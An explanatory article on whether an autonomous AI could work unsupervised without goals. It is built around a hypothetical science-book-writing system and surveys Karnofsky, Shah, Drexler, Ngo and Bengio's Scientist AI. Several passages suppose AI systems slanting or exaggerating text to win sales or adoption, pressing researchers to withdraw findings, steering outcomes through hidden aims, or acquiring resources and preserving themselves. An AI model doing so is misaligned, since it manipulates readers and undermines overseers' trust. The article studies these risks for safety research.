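# Autonomous AI systems without goals: can a machine work unsupervised and still be only a tool?

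## What the example describes, and the terms it needs

An autonomous AI system without goals is a computer system that works for long stretches without instruction and without trying to bring about any effect in the world. The idea matters in AI safety because many of the field's worries are about goals. A system that pursues a result has a reason to gather money and computing power and to keep itself running, since these help with almost any result. Researchers call such intermediate aims instrumental goals. A system that pursues nothing would have no such reason, however long it ran and however much it knew. Some researchers regard autonomy without goals as ordinary engineering. Others think that a machine able to do difficult work alone for years must already have goals in every sense that matters. Still others doubt that the question has an answer independent of how an observer chooses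 to describe the machine.

The standard example is a machine that writes science books. It reads new papers as they come out and publishes accurate books based on them, and no human tells it what to do next. A similar example appears in *Book Review* (2019), a post on the blog Slate Star Codex about Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*. The post argues that evolution had to combine book-writing and strategic planning in one kind of intelligence, which came with goals and drives, but that engineers can build these abilities separately, as they did with cars and cranes.

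### One cycle of the book-writing system

Suppose the system covers medicine, and one night it finds forty new papers in the databases it can reach. It downloads them and extracts their claims and the supporting numbers, such as how much a drug lowered blood pressure, in how many patients, and over how many weeks. Some claims conflict, with two small trials reporting a benefit and a larger one finding none. The system weighs them by sample size and study design and settles on a wording, perhaps that the evidence leans against the drug. It drafts a revised chapter, compares each sentence with the passage it is based on, and corrects any that claim more than the passage supports. Then it uploads the new edition and searches the databases again.

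Most of this is familiar. Beta Writer, a program from Springer Nature and Goethe University Frankfurt, turned 1,086 papers into a footnoted book on lithium-ion batteries, according to Physics Today's *here come the robot authors* and Axios' *An AI-written science book* (2019).

During the cycle, the system must choose which papers to fetch, which trial to trust, and when a chapter is good enough. It can make all of these choices by comparing texts with other texts. Accuracy in this example means how well the book matches the published evidence, so the system, as described, doesn't need to find out what readers do with the book. A human who wrote it would usually want something more, such as royalties or a change in how doctors prescribe. The example supposes that the system can have the same competence without wanting these further things.

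Publication still has effects. A doctor may read the new chapter and stop prescribing the drug, and the system will have helped to cause that. But a system can cause an effect without choosing its output for the sake of that effect, just as a barometer can cause people to cancel picnics.

### Autonomy and goal-directedness

A system is *autonomous* if it runs and chooses its next step without a human instruction for each step. An autonomous system may or may not have a purpose. A system is *goal-directed* if it chooses outputs because of their expected outcome, and changes them when other outputs would better achieve it. An *outcome* is a state of the world outside the system's own text, such as what readers believe or which studies get funded. Greater public trust in vaccines is an outcome in this sense, but a well-sourced chapter on vaccines is not. An *agent* is both autonomous and goal-directed.

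| | Not goal-directed | Goal-directed |
|---|---|---|
| **Not autonomous** | A pocket calculator | A route planner that searches for the fastest route when somebody asks |
| **Autonomous** | A backup program that copies changed files every night | A trading agent that buys and sells all day to raise the value of an account |

A backup program is a more familiar example of something like the book-writing system. Every night it compares the files on a disk with their last copies and copies whatever has changed, and it would keep doing so even if nobody ever needed a backup again. Programmers call such background programs daemons. A commenter under Stuart Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* (2014) took the name as a hint that moving from question-answerer to tool to agent is a natural progression in process automation. That may be how products tend to develop, but backup programs have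 run unattended for decades without becoming agents, though they are also very simple.

The route planner's place in its cell needs a caveat. It searches for the route with the earliest arrival, which is a state of the world, and it changes its answer when a road closes. But it ranks routes on the assumption that somebody drives them, and doesn't rank messages by what drivers do after reading them. A planner that ranked messages this way might understate the length of a detour so that drivers who distrust long detours would accept it. In the discussion under Armstrong's earlier post *Tools versus agents* (2012), one commenter drew the same distinction, saying that a tool correctly reports which plans score highest and isn't trying to produce whatever report would raise the score. The distinction also applies to books. A system can write a chapter that ranks ten cancer-screening programmes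 by the lives each would save without choosing any of the words to get one of them funded.

The thermostat has no agreed place in the table. It is autonomous, because it compares a room's temperature with a set point and switches the heating on or off without being prompted. Whether it is goal-directed depends on the definition. Cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in animals and machines, defined purposeful behaviour by a closed loop of sensing, comparing with a target and correcting, and a thermostat has that loop. Orange Pill Wiki's *Goal-Directed Agency* attributes two claims to a 2025 paper by the psychologist Michael Tomasello in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*: that a thermostat is goal-directed, and that language models, despite their sophistication, lack the loop. The wiki is a third-party summary and weak evidence of what Tomasello wrote, but the position is recognisable.

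Other writers think agency requires more than a loop. *A Matter of Time* (2026), a paper on the general theory of agency, notes that an outside observer usually fixes a machine's goal in advance, and that a system can correct disturbances without anticipating anything. On its account, a system has agency only if it adjusts its behaviour based on what has not happened yet. The thermostat makes no forecast and never compares two ways of warming the room, so it also fails the definition above, which requires an expected outcome and a comparison with alternatives. If the word "expected" were removed, the thermostat would meet that definition. This sensitivity to wording is one reason researchers have looked for formal tests of goal-directedness.

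The dispute applies to the book-writing system because its checking step is also a feedback loop. The system finds a mismatch between draft and source, revises, and checks again. If every feedback loop counts as the pursuit of a goal, then the system has a goal of a sort, which is that the two texts agree. That goal would give it no reason to prefer one state of its readers over another. How reassuring this is depends on whether the goal remains only about text once the system becomes good at reaching it.

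Both properties also come in degrees. The owner might approve each chapter, look at the website once a year, or have forgotten that the system exists. A program might choose between two headlines by comparing their predicted clicks, and follow fixed steps for everything else.

### Three ways to build it

Nothing said so far fixes how the machine works inside, and much of the disagreement turns on that. Three designs fit the description.

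In the **fixed-pipeline version**, a programmer writes the sequence of steps once and a trained model fills in each step. Ordinary program code around the model, known as a scaffold, fetches the papers at midnight. It sends each paper to the model with a request to list the claims, then sends the lists back with a request to mark the conflicts, and so on until the upload. The model stops after answering each request. If an important paper is behind a paywall, the code logs an error and moves to the next one.

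The **planning version** decides for itself what to read, check and write next to finish a good book. It keeps an outline, finds that the chapter on sleep rests on one old review, and looks for newer work, but the best data are behind a paywall. It can then write around the gap, search for a free draft of the paper, or email the researchers and ask. The email would be a small step outside the text, because the system would send it for its effect on someone else. The planning version is the hard case because its end is still a book, which is not an outcome under the definition above, but it chooses some of the means for their effects on the world.

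The **outcome-trained version** gets its training signal from what happens after publication. Its developers record each edition's sales or citations, or check how well its statements hold up against the following year's papers. They then adjust the model to make it more likely to write the way it did in the successful editions. All of these measures, including accuracy, can be affected by the book itself, because they are taken after people have had a chance to read it.

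Systems similar to the outcome-trained version are already in everyday use. In *Thinking of tool AIs* (2019), Michele Campolo discussed YouTube's recommendation algorithm, which ranks videos largely by predicted watch time. He imagined hardware getting faster and human willpower getting weaker until people spent almost the whole day on the site. Even then, he observed, the algorithm would not resist shutdown, collect resources or build a model of itself in order to improve. It would still behave like a tool, but its effects would be close to catastrophic. Showing that a system is not an agent therefore does not show that it is harmless.

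The three versions might publish the same book, word for word, on their first day. Their differences show up when a source disappears, readers' tastes shift, or a misleading sentence would sell better than an accurate one.

### What training selects for and what the system pursues

Developers train a model by repeatedly adjusting its numerical parameters so that its outputs score better on some measure, which is what the training selects for. Knowing this part of the model's history does not establish what the model pursues when it runs, if it pursues anything, because that depends on how it picks its outputs now. Similarly, natural selection favoured moths that left many offspring, but moths do not decide where to fly by estimating how many offspring they will have.

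If developers reward an outcome-trained version for sales, training could produce either of two systems. One writes short chapters with confident titles and puts a surprising finding on the first page. Training strengthened these habits because they sold well, and the system now applies them without any representation of a buyer. Only the other system is goal-directed. It has learned a model of buyers, uses it to predict how well candidate chapters will sell, and keeps the one with the highest predicted sales.

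A change in the market would distinguish the writer with habits from the writer with a model of buyers. Suppose that readers tire of short chapters and the system reads a survey saying so. The writer with habits would report the survey accurately but keep writing short chapters until somebody retrained it, while the writer with a model of buyers would switch to long ones in the next edition. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) makes the same distinction in its definition of "functional agency". The first condition is that a system generates actions directed towards some objective, which the paper includes to separate goal-directed behaviour from undirected or habitual behaviour. The test is less clear in practice because a large model can mix both, using habits for most sentences and something like a forecast for the title.

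A system can also pursue an outcome that its training never rewarded, simply because an instruction names it. If someone tells the planning version to make its book as widely read as possible, it may apply its general planning skill to increasing readership, although nobody trained it on readership figures. Training can affect the fixed-pipeline version too. Its steps are fixed, but if human raters rewarded the model used in those steps for pleasing answers, it may lean towards pleasing answers in every chapter. This tendency can pull the text away from the evidence even though it is not yet a goal.

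### Karnofsky's tool and the missing human

The word "tool" entered this debate in May 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research organisation that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. Karnofsky agreed that an artificial general intelligence built as an agent would be dangerous, but argued that nobody needed to build one that way. Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* quotes his definitions of the two, which differ in only one step. Both first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a set of data D. A tool then summarises the calculation for a user, including what A is, which intermediate effects it would have, and which other actions score well. An agent executes A. The LessWrong wiki page *Tool AI* gives Karnofsky's example of a tool, Google Maps, which plots a route with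 complex algorithms and then shows it to the driver instead of driving the car.

Critics replied within weeks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, argued that a tool AI would be about as hard to specify and make safe as an agent. Armstrong's objection concerned the summary that the system gives its user. A superintelligent system's plan might run to thousands of obscure steps, so the user would depend entirely on how the system described it, and the criteria for a good description would matter as much as goals do in an agent. If the criterion is that people in the future will agree the summary was good, the system can rank a disastrous plan highest because its description is attractive. Armstrong applied the same argument to any system that judges the quality of its answer by how people react to it. That includes the outcome-trained version of the book-writing system,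 where the reaction is citations and sales, but not the fixed-pipeline version, as long as its checks compare drafts only with sources.

Both sides in 2012 assumed that a person would ask the question, read the answer and decide whether to act. The book-writing system has no such person. Its readers may act on what they read, as that person could, but none of them asked the question, and none has the job of vetting a chapter, which the system publishes before anyone reads it.

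The old definitions therefore give no single answer on whether the book-writing system is a tool. Under Karnofsky's two steps, it looks like an agent because it carries out an action, publication, but the fixed-pipeline version differs from an agent because it never calculates which action would maximise anything. The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, uses "tool AI" for systems whose every action a human approves and executes, which excludes the book-writing system because it does its own uploading. The wiki page contrasts tools with agents that have their own action and goal-seeking behaviour, and this system acts but perhaps does not seek goals. Campolo cites a further criterion from Drexler, who described AI services as delivering bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time. A single cycle of the book-writing system could meet this criterion, but a ten-year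 run with no planned end could not.

The book-writing system, then, is a tool only in a revised sense of the word, meaning an AI that computes and reports but pursues no outcome of its own. This definition keeps Karnofsky's idea that a tool has no goals but drops his idea that a human acts on its output. That human also caught mistakes, so an unsupervised system can still print errors, such as a wrong dose, even if it pursues nothing.

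### What "AI agent" means in current usage

Most current definitions of agency would make the book-writing system hard to describe, because they combine autonomy with having goals, and the system has only the first. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) explains agency as the capacity to act without external direction or control, then describes AI agents as systems that determine and execute sequences of actions towards specific goals without step-by-step guidance. The same combination appears in medical ethics, where *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) follows Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook in saying that an agent perceives and acts on its environment "in a goal-directed and autonomous way".

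The word "autonomy" often implies a goal, even when none is mentioned. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, observed that AI and robotics researchers generally use it to mean the capacity to operate independently of human guidance, and that they assume a fixed goal against which to judge the system's actions. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) likewise holds that in all so-called autonomous systems, somebody outside the system sets the goals and rules, and the system then pursues the task. These descriptions fit drones and self-driving cars well, but they exclude a system that someone has started on a procedure with no target state of the world.

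There are practical reasons for bundling agency with autonomy. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a study of whom people hold responsible when AI is involved in harm, uses "agent" and "autonomy" almost interchangeably because autonomy, though only one component of agency, was the only one that varied between its scenarios. Most commercial agents also have both properties, so a definition that combines them seldom misleads buyers.

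A few writers separate autonomy from agency. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. It treats agency, the capacity to act intentionally, as a separate property that can be adjusted to govern agents. Its example of high autonomy is an agent that runs continuously in the background and processes large volumes of calculations with no user watching. This example is close to the backup program in the table, although the paper still calls it an agent and uses "intention" broadly enough to cover any impetus for action.

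Autonomy is difficult to measure even by itself, because how many things a system can do and how closely anyone watches it are separate quantities. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose a scale that runs from A.0, where the system depends entirely on the person or group directing it, through A.1, a single automated task, and A.2, a range of such tasks, up to A.5, where the system performs all tasks without oversight or control. The book-writing system has the narrow range of A.1 but the absence of oversight of A.5.

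*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) defines autonomy differently, by who holds authority over an agent. An agent is autonomous when no person or institution retains a mandate over its behaviour, wherever its goals came from. A self-driving car whose owner picks the destination and can override the trip counts as delegated. The paper calls the car's ability to drive unaided "operational self-sufficiency", which is what autonomy means in the table above. Neither legal ownership nor the power to switch a system off counts as a mandate. So if a book-writing system counted as an agent at all, it could become autonomous in the paper's sense without any change to its code, because its owner had abandoned it while a standing order kept paying for the server.

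## The view that such systems are coherent and can be built

When Rohin Shah began working in AI safety, he thought the field's main problem was to give an AI the right utility function, a rule that scores every possible state of the world by how good it is. In *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, he traced this belief to an assumption in what he had read, that any superintelligent AI must be maximising such a function over the long term. The assumption was hard to question because authors rarely stated it, but Shah came to reject it. A programmer can write an algorithm that selects actions without searching through the alternatives and rating their consequences. The resulting system acts as it does because somebody programmed it that way, and Shah holds that this remains true when the system is intelligent. According to the coherence arguments, others can exploit an agent whose preferences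 are inconsistent, but Shah denied that these arguments show that an agent must have preferences at all.

He claimed only that nobody knew enough to rule out a highly capable system of this kind, not that he knew how to build one. He also expected developers to build goal-directed systems by default, because such systems are economically efficient.

In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Shah explained what he meant by a goal using two programs that play noughts and crosses. One runs minimax, a procedure that looks ahead through the possible games and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. The other looks up each position in a giant table and plays the move listed there. The two play identically until somebody reverses the rules so that three in a row loses. The minimax program applies the new rules and still plays perfectly, while the table program keeps completing rows and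 loses to almost anyone. For Shah, saying that a system has a goal is a way of predicting what it will do in circumstances it hasn't met. "It is trying to win" correctly predicts the minimax program's moves under the new rules, but not the table program's.

One commenter replied that whoever drew up the table must have had winning in mind. Shah agreed, but said that the goal that determines a system's behaviour need not be inside the system. The same is true of the fixed-pipeline version of the book-writing system, whose owner wanted science books but whose code only runs through its steps.

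The table program shows that acting without a goal is coherent. It is poor evidence that a capable system can act without one, because a change of rules shows that the program has no goal but also makes it useless. A book-writing system has to deal with papers that nobody foresaw. Shah needed an example that copes better with novelty, so he proposed an imitator.

### Imitating people who have goals

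In imitation learning, developers record what a person does in many situations and train a model to do what that person would do. Shah gave such a model as an example of an AI that acts in the world without being goal-directed. An AI trained this way to write books would learn from records of human science writers at work, including which papers they opened, which they put aside and what they wrote.

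A commenter objected that the people being imitated have goals. In a situation outside the training data, the imitator can predict what such a person would do only by working out what would serve the person's goals, which is the same computation a goal-directed agent performs. If it can't do this, it fails to generalise and looks more like a tool than an agent. The commenter conceded that people are only partly goal-directed, so a good copy of them would be too.

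Shah accepted that way out and said it was enough for his claim. He also argued that if an assistant pursues X because its user does, and switches to Y when the user switches, it was really directed at whatever the user wanted. Such an assistant would also lack some of the instrumental goals of a system that pursued X for itself.

Another participant asked what would make the assistant switch, since a model whose training had ended would presumably go on pursuing X. Shah accepted this and said he had been thinking of a larger system that includes continued training on the person's behaviour. This matters for a machine that works unsupervised, because nobody may be supplying new demonstrations. If a book-writing system was trained only once, on writers who slanted their chapters to make readers eat less salt, it could go on slanting chapters about salt for years.

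Shah still expected an imitator to pursue fewer instrumental goals than a person would. It would gather resources in the ways it had seen the person do so. An imitator that could estimate its own uncertainty would respond to an unfamiliar resource by looking for more evidence of what the person would do. He admitted that imitation learning as developers practised it had no such safeguard. A model trained that way would extrapolate somehow, and might take the resource, leave it alone or burn it.

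A further comment supports the idea better by comparing how people and imitators improve. A person who becomes more capable gets better at achieving their own ends, while a more capable imitator is supposed to get better at copying the person as they were. A more capable imitating book-writer would therefore produce what its human models would have written, with fewer lapses, but wouldn't become steadily better at selling books. Shah later said, in the discussion under *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, that he would no longer call a system that pursues other people's goals "not goal-directed", though he still thought the difference important. On that later view, the imitator has borrowed and limited goals, which is a weaker claim than the original.

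### Drexler's services: jobs that end

A different defence starts from how engineers already build software. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) pictures advanced AI as a large collection of services with limited tasks, budgets and running times. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* contrasts such a service with an agent that pursues open-ended goals with no time limit.

Drexler's argument depends on the task having an end. Money, computing power and continued operation help a system only if it has a future in which to use them. His example is Google's translation system, whose only goal is to translate the sentence it has been given. Greater intelligence would improve the result without widening the task, and acquiring servers would only delay the translation. Drexler supports the point with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level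 of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Others cite the thesis to warn that a highly intelligent machine might have a terrible goal, but Drexler points out that it also allows such a machine to have a goal it can complete in two seconds.

A system with a limited job can still have broad knowledge. A good translation system needs to understand sport, jokes and human motives, but its task is still to turn one string of text into another. Likewise, the book-writing system may need to know a lot about how doctors think to understand a paper on prescribing habits, but that knowledge doesn't require it to change how they prescribe.

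Drexler also argued that optimising a system for one task strips away its other abilities, much as a car built for racing can't carry a load of passengers. The argument assumes that developers give the system a bounded objective and penalise it for the resources it uses. It has held up less well than the other two. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years later, faults the report for neglecting foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Its author had got the impression from the report that developers would train a model from scratch for each task.

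In his four-year update to *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler says he had envisioned specialised systems providing specialised services. He took large language models as evidence that intelligence can emerge without goals, but he called this far from reassuring. Depending on the prompt, the same models readily act as a system that pursues goals, or propose plans for world conquest. He also now thought general agents might be easier to build than he had supposed. For the book-writing system, this means the step that extracts claims from papers may use a model that could also plan a publicity campaign. The request and the scaffold then limit the job, because the model's abilities no longer do.

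### The book-writing system as a chain of services

Drexler worked through a comparable case, a system that designs engineering products. One component talks to the client, and another turns the client's loose description into a technical specification. A third generates, simulates and scores candidate designs, and a shared library stores the results for reuse. He observed that no component has the task of improving itself or of bringing about some preferred state of the world.

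The book-writing system's nightly cycle divides in the same way, with a separate service for each step from search to publication. The extraction service, for example, receives one paper, returns its claims with the supporting passages, and stops. Each service has a time limit, perhaps ten minutes, and returns whatever it has when time runs out. The scaffold restarts the chain the next night.

This layout gives the owner some control over what the system can aim at. As Drexler notes, a component can't pass on information it doesn't have. If no component receives sales figures or reviews, the drafting service can't learn from them which chapters sold. The protection is partial, because a model trained on ordinary text can already predict fairly well what sort of title attracts buyers.

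Every link in the chain is bounded, but the whole chain may run for ten years and could have a tendency that no single link has. Drexler accepts that something like this happens. People maintain and fund the services they find useful, so a population of services drifts towards what looks like self-preservation, even though none of them plans to survive. He calls such drifts tropisms, after the way plants grow towards light, and says that attributing a will to them is like attributing a will to an economy.

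Shah thought short jobs offered less protection, noting that a bounded service could still be goal-directed while it ran. He sketched a pair of services in which one makes plans and the other carries out the next step for an hour, then leaves instructions for the steps after it. If tonight's run leaves a note to ask the sleep researchers for their data again on Monday, the system as a whole may pursue those data for weeks, although every job in it ends on time. To find out whether a chain of services has acquired a lasting aim, an engineer should therefore look at what passes from one run to the next. The fixed-pipeline version passes on the latest edition and a log of errors, while the planning version passes on an outline of work still to be done.

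### Which parts of an agent each version has

Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas divide agency into four parts, which they illustrate with a person making tea. The person has a *goal*, the cup of tea; *implementation capacity*, the ability to act, here with hands and legs; *situational awareness*, the knowledge of where they are and where the kettle is; and *planning capacity*, which lets them choose to go downstairs and put the kettle on. A human has all four, but people often divide them among several parties. A client brings goals to a coach, who supplies plans. A doctor treating a patient in a coma supplies everything except the goals, which are the patient's.

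On this account, planning capacity is a function that takes a description of a situation and a goal, and returns an action that would help achieve the goal. The function can serve a goal that its owner doesn't hold, as when a householder works out how a burglar would get in. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas conclude that a system could give useful plans without having goals of its own in any meaningful sense. They caution that in practice developers may find it hard to build strong general planning without accidentally including something goal-directed, whose ulterior motives would distort the plans.

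The fixed-pipeline version has implementation capacity, because it can download papers and upload books. Its situational awareness is limited to the claims in the papers it is processing. The model inside it may be able to plan, but the code never prompts it to, because the programmer did the planning in advance. The owner wants science books, but the system itself has no goal.

The planning version can also send emails. It has information about where the manuscript is thin and who might hold the missing data, and it makes plans. Whether it has the fourth part depends on whether the system's own text counts as an outcome. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas say that an agent with a goal intends the world to be different from how it is, and a finished book on a server is a small difference. If the text doesn't count, the planning version has only passing goals, such as getting a researcher to reply.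 *Book Review* raises a related doubt about Drexler's services. People choose what to read and whose advice to seek according to what they are trying to achieve, and its author was unsure whether machines could keep working without doing the same.

The outcome-trained version gets its first three parts from whichever design its developers started with. It has the fourth part only if training gave it a model of buyers that it uses to choose chapters, rather than just habits that lead to sales.

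### Ngo's six traits

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, describes goal-directedness as a set of abilities that a system can have to different degrees. He lists six as a starting point. The table applies them to two versions of the book-writing system and to a full agent.

| Trait | Fixed-pipeline version | Planning version | Full agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-awareness** | None needed; no step concerns the system itself | Keeps track of its own drafts and tools | Understands that it is part of the world and affects it |
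| **Planning** | None while running; the programmer set the sequence | Compares many ways to research and write a book | Considers a wide range of plans, including very long ones |
| **Consequentialism** | Compares drafts with sources | Picks steps by their effect on the manuscript, and sometimes on people it writes to | Picks plans by the value of their outcomes |
| **Scale** | One night's papers | One book, over weeks or months | Effects far away and far in the future |
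| **Coherence** | Steps can work against each other | One outline guides all the work | The whole system carries out the plan it judges best |
| **Flexibility** | Logs an error and moves on | Looks for another route | Revises its plans whenever circumstances change |

The planning version is close to the full agent in planning, coherence and flexibility. They differ mostly in scale (how far the system's concerns reach) and consequentialism (whether it judges plans by what happens outside the book). These traits also matter most for instrumental goals, because Ngo thinks a system has reason to seek power only if its final goals are large enough for power to help.

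Ngo argues that training has to select for agency, which doesn't appear just because a system is intelligent enough. He cites Moravec's paradox, the observation that the skills humans find hardest are often the easiest for machines, and suggests that the ability to do scientific research may be easier to build than desires, which lie deeper in human nature. He can imagine language models that answer questions no human can, yet have none of the six traits.

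However, he notes that an AI trained in a complex environment, especially one with competitors, will usually do better if it thinks about the long-term effects of its actions, and that commercial pressure favours more agentic designs. His argument therefore supports the fixed-pipeline version better than the planning version. A developer who rewards a system for finished books selects for planning, coherence and flexibility, even without intending to build an agent.

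### Is "write accurate books" a goal?

An instruction to write accurate books sounds like a goal to most people, because it names a result and the planning version works towards that result for months. The best reply is that accuracy is a standard for the text, met when the book matches the published evidence, rather than a preference about outcomes in the world, such as what readers believe.

The two systems behave differently when readers misunderstand a correct sentence. Suppose a chapter correctly reports that a drug doubles the risk of a rare blood clot, from one patient in 10,000 to two. Readers notice the word "doubles" and stop taking the drug. A system that applies only the standard will leave the sentence alone because it still matches the paper, while one that prefers readers to have true beliefs will rewrite it. The second system might even print a smaller increase than the paper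 found, if the false figure gave frightened readers a better idea of the danger.

A commenter under *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* similarly distinguished two kinds of oracle, an AI that answers questions. One searches its model of the world for a fixed number of steps and gives its best answer, without modelling what the answer will cause. The other aims to bring the user's beliefs closer to reality. The commenter argued that the first kind could never deceive or manipulate, because both require modelling the effects of one's words, but thought it was an open question how to build one. Proposals to train a predictor with no stake in outcomes are based on the same idea.

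A system can meet this standard and still consider consequences. Drexler showed how advice can take account of results without being designed to win acceptance. For example, a screening programme might save 100 lives if a government adopted it, with a 30% chance of adoption after an honest chapter and a 60% chance after an exaggerated one. A system that maximises expected lives saved would exaggerate, because doing so raises the expected number from 30 to 60. Drexler proposed scoring each option by its value *if adopted*. Exaggeration then gains nothing, because the score leaves out the probability of adoption and is 100 lives for either chapter.

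The reply is strongest for the fixed-pipeline version, where the programmer has already chosen the subjects. The planning version can also choose what to write about, and the standard doesn't specify which subjects to prefer. Later checks will find mistakes in a chapter on a disputed drug but almost none in a chapter on the bones of the knee. A system with the goal of matching its text to its sources as closely as possible could therefore replace controversial subjects with settled anatomy over a few editions. It would deceive nobody, but readers looking for the latest research would no longer find it.

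The owner could respond with a rule that every new medical paper must get a paragraph. The system could then no longer skip papers, but it could still improve the match between its text and the papers by getting the papers changed. If a paper is ambiguous, the system can email its authors and ask them to publish a clarification, as good science writers do. But a system that chose its emails by how much they would raise its accuracy score might also press a team to withdraw a sound finding that was awkward to summarise. It would then be acting to change what the papers say, so its standard would have become a preference about the world outside its own text, even though the wording of the standard had not changed.

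Another difficulty is that even a narrow goal can leave resource use unlimited. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking, around 1990, that a system could pursue the best possible chess by turning all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. "The most accurate possible book" is open-ended in the same way, because another round of checking might always find another error. Drexler's services avoid this by working within a budget and a deadline, so the task is to write the most accurate chapter the system can by midnight on the computers it has.

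Ngo doubted that a system would interpret its task so literally. If developers reward an AI for solving mathematics problems without giving it a chance to seize more computers during training, it may learn to solve them by thinking, and not by any means possible. He compared this to how people get coffee. Someone could order ten coffees to make sure that at least one arrives, but most people don't think of getting a coffee as maximising the probability of having one. A planning version with this kind of goal would write without the paywalled source and not consider breaking into the publisher's server. Ngo thought this the more natural result for a task as specific as solving one mathematics problem, but he was unsure which kind of goal training would produce by default. He also warned that goals learned on small tasks can grow, since evolution never selected people for caring about events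 several centuries away, yet some people now devote their lives to such events.

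## The proposal to build a predictor with no stake in outcomes

Drexler's services and the fixed-pipeline version limit the tasks a model is given, but the model may already have developed goals in training. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, wants to prevent this by changing how models are trained. He launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025. TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* describes LawZero's planned system as able to understand the world and make statistical predictions about it, but without the agency to act independently.

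Bengio thinks today's usual training can give a model goals in two ways. Developers first train the model to imitate human writing, and it may also pick up human drives, such as self-preservation. They then reward it for answers that people approve of, which favours answers chosen for their effect on the reader. Bengio and his colleagues call the result *implicit agency*, meaning goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified and may not be able to detect in what the model writes.

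### Theories and probabilities

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposed an alternative called Scientist AI, which has two parts. A *world model* generates theories that would explain its observations and assigns each theory a probability. An *inference machine* then estimates the probability of an answer to any question by combining what the theories imply.

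Suppose a small trial finds that a drug lowers blood pressure. The world model assigns a probability of 0.7 to the theory that the drug works and 0.3 to the theory that the trial was flawed. A second trial has a 0.9 chance of finding a benefit if the drug works and a 0.2 chance if the first trial was flawed. The inference machine therefore calculates the probability that a second trial will find a benefit as 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.69. This accounts for uncertainty about both which theory is true and what would happen under each.

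For a given world model, every question has a single correct probability, which the inference machine tries to approximate. Bengio values this because it leaves the machine little freedom in choosing its output. A science writer can choose among a dozen accurate descriptions of a drug to find the one that will sell the most books, but a machine that has to report a probability of 0.69 can't make that kind of choice. The inference machine also keeps no memory of earlier questions, so it can't begin a scheme in one answer and continue it in the next unless something outside it passes information between them. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) compared such a predictor to the laws of physics, which yield predictions without any preference about what happens.

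### Separating claims from facts

LawZero followed the proposal with a formal argument in the summer of 2026. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) divides the machine into a predictor and a scaffold, which together form the *System*. The predictor takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. The scaffold calls the predictor and other tools and determines what to release. It contains a *guardrail*, which uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the probability of a named harm, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large.

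Before training, a pipeline has to sort the data into two kinds of record. Direct measurements, proven theorems and the outputs of computations count as facts. Almost everything else is recorded as a claim that somebody made, with its source and date. Bengio and colleagues use the example of the Flat Earth Society's statement that the Earth accelerates constantly upwards. The record is true because the society did make the statement, so the predictor can learn from it while assigning the claim itself a probability near zero.

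A second component, the *explainer*, proposes unobserved statements that might account for each record. When a record reports that somebody claimed X, the explainer must include "X is true" among the candidates. Training therefore teaches the predictor to estimate whether claims are true, even in fields where its data include few direct measurements. A user can later ask whether a drug works and get the predictor's estimate instead of what a typical author would have written.

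Bengio and colleagues specify what this pipeline must achieve but don't give an algorithm for it. They also require the model to be trained from scratch, so developers couldn't get the full design by adjusting an existing chatbot.

### What training rewards

The training target comes from Bayesian statistics, the theory of how evidence should change probabilities. A *prior*, P₀, assigns a probability to every possible causal account of the world before any data arrive, giving simpler accounts higher probabilities. Updating the prior on a dataset Dₙ of n observations gives the *posterior*, Pₙ, and Pₙ(y | x) is the probability that statement y is true given context x. The predictor's estimate of this probability is Q(y | x).

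Training minimises a quantity J(Q), which measures how far the answers of the predictor Q are from the posterior Pₙ. J is zero if Q matches Pₙ on every question and positive otherwise. No computer could calculate Pₙ exactly over so many statements, so a real predictor can only approximate it. "Honest" here means only that an answer depends on the prior, the data and the kind of model, and never on what the answer would bring about, so an honest predictor can still be wrong if its data are poor.

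A further requirement is that nothing that shapes the predictor, including how developers choose among saved versions, may reward or select it because of the consequences of releasing its answers. The predictor may still forecast those consequences. For example, developers could ask whether a new chapter will reduce prescriptions of a drug and penalise an answer that departs from the posterior, but they couldn't penalise the predictor because prescriptions fell. If prescriptions do fall, developers may add that fact to the dataset for a later training run, as one more thing to explain. These rules exclude the outcome-trained version of the book-writing system, even when the outcome is next year's measured accuracy. Bengio and colleagues call training that meets these rules *consequence-invariant*, and the resulting predictor *disinterested*.

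They also state the idea mathematically. If the prior treats two futures as interchangeable, swapping their labels throughout turns a predictor into a relabelled twin, and consequence-invariant training must treat the two predictors alike. In one of their examples, a counter moves up or down by one at each step, and within limits the published forecast of an upward move becomes its true probability. Many forecasts would then be accurate, so a predictor with a hidden aim could steer the counter without making errors. An invariant predictor can't push the counter towards +5 from both sides, because swapping up and down would turn it into one that pushes towards −5. It could still push the counter towards zero, which the swap leaves unchanged, so the symmetry rules out only some hidden aims.

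### The argument that dangerous predictors are rare

If training reached the posterior exactly, the safety argument would be short, because the posterior has no aim that its answers could serve. Real training stops earlier, so the argument depends on what kinds of imperfect predictor it might produce.

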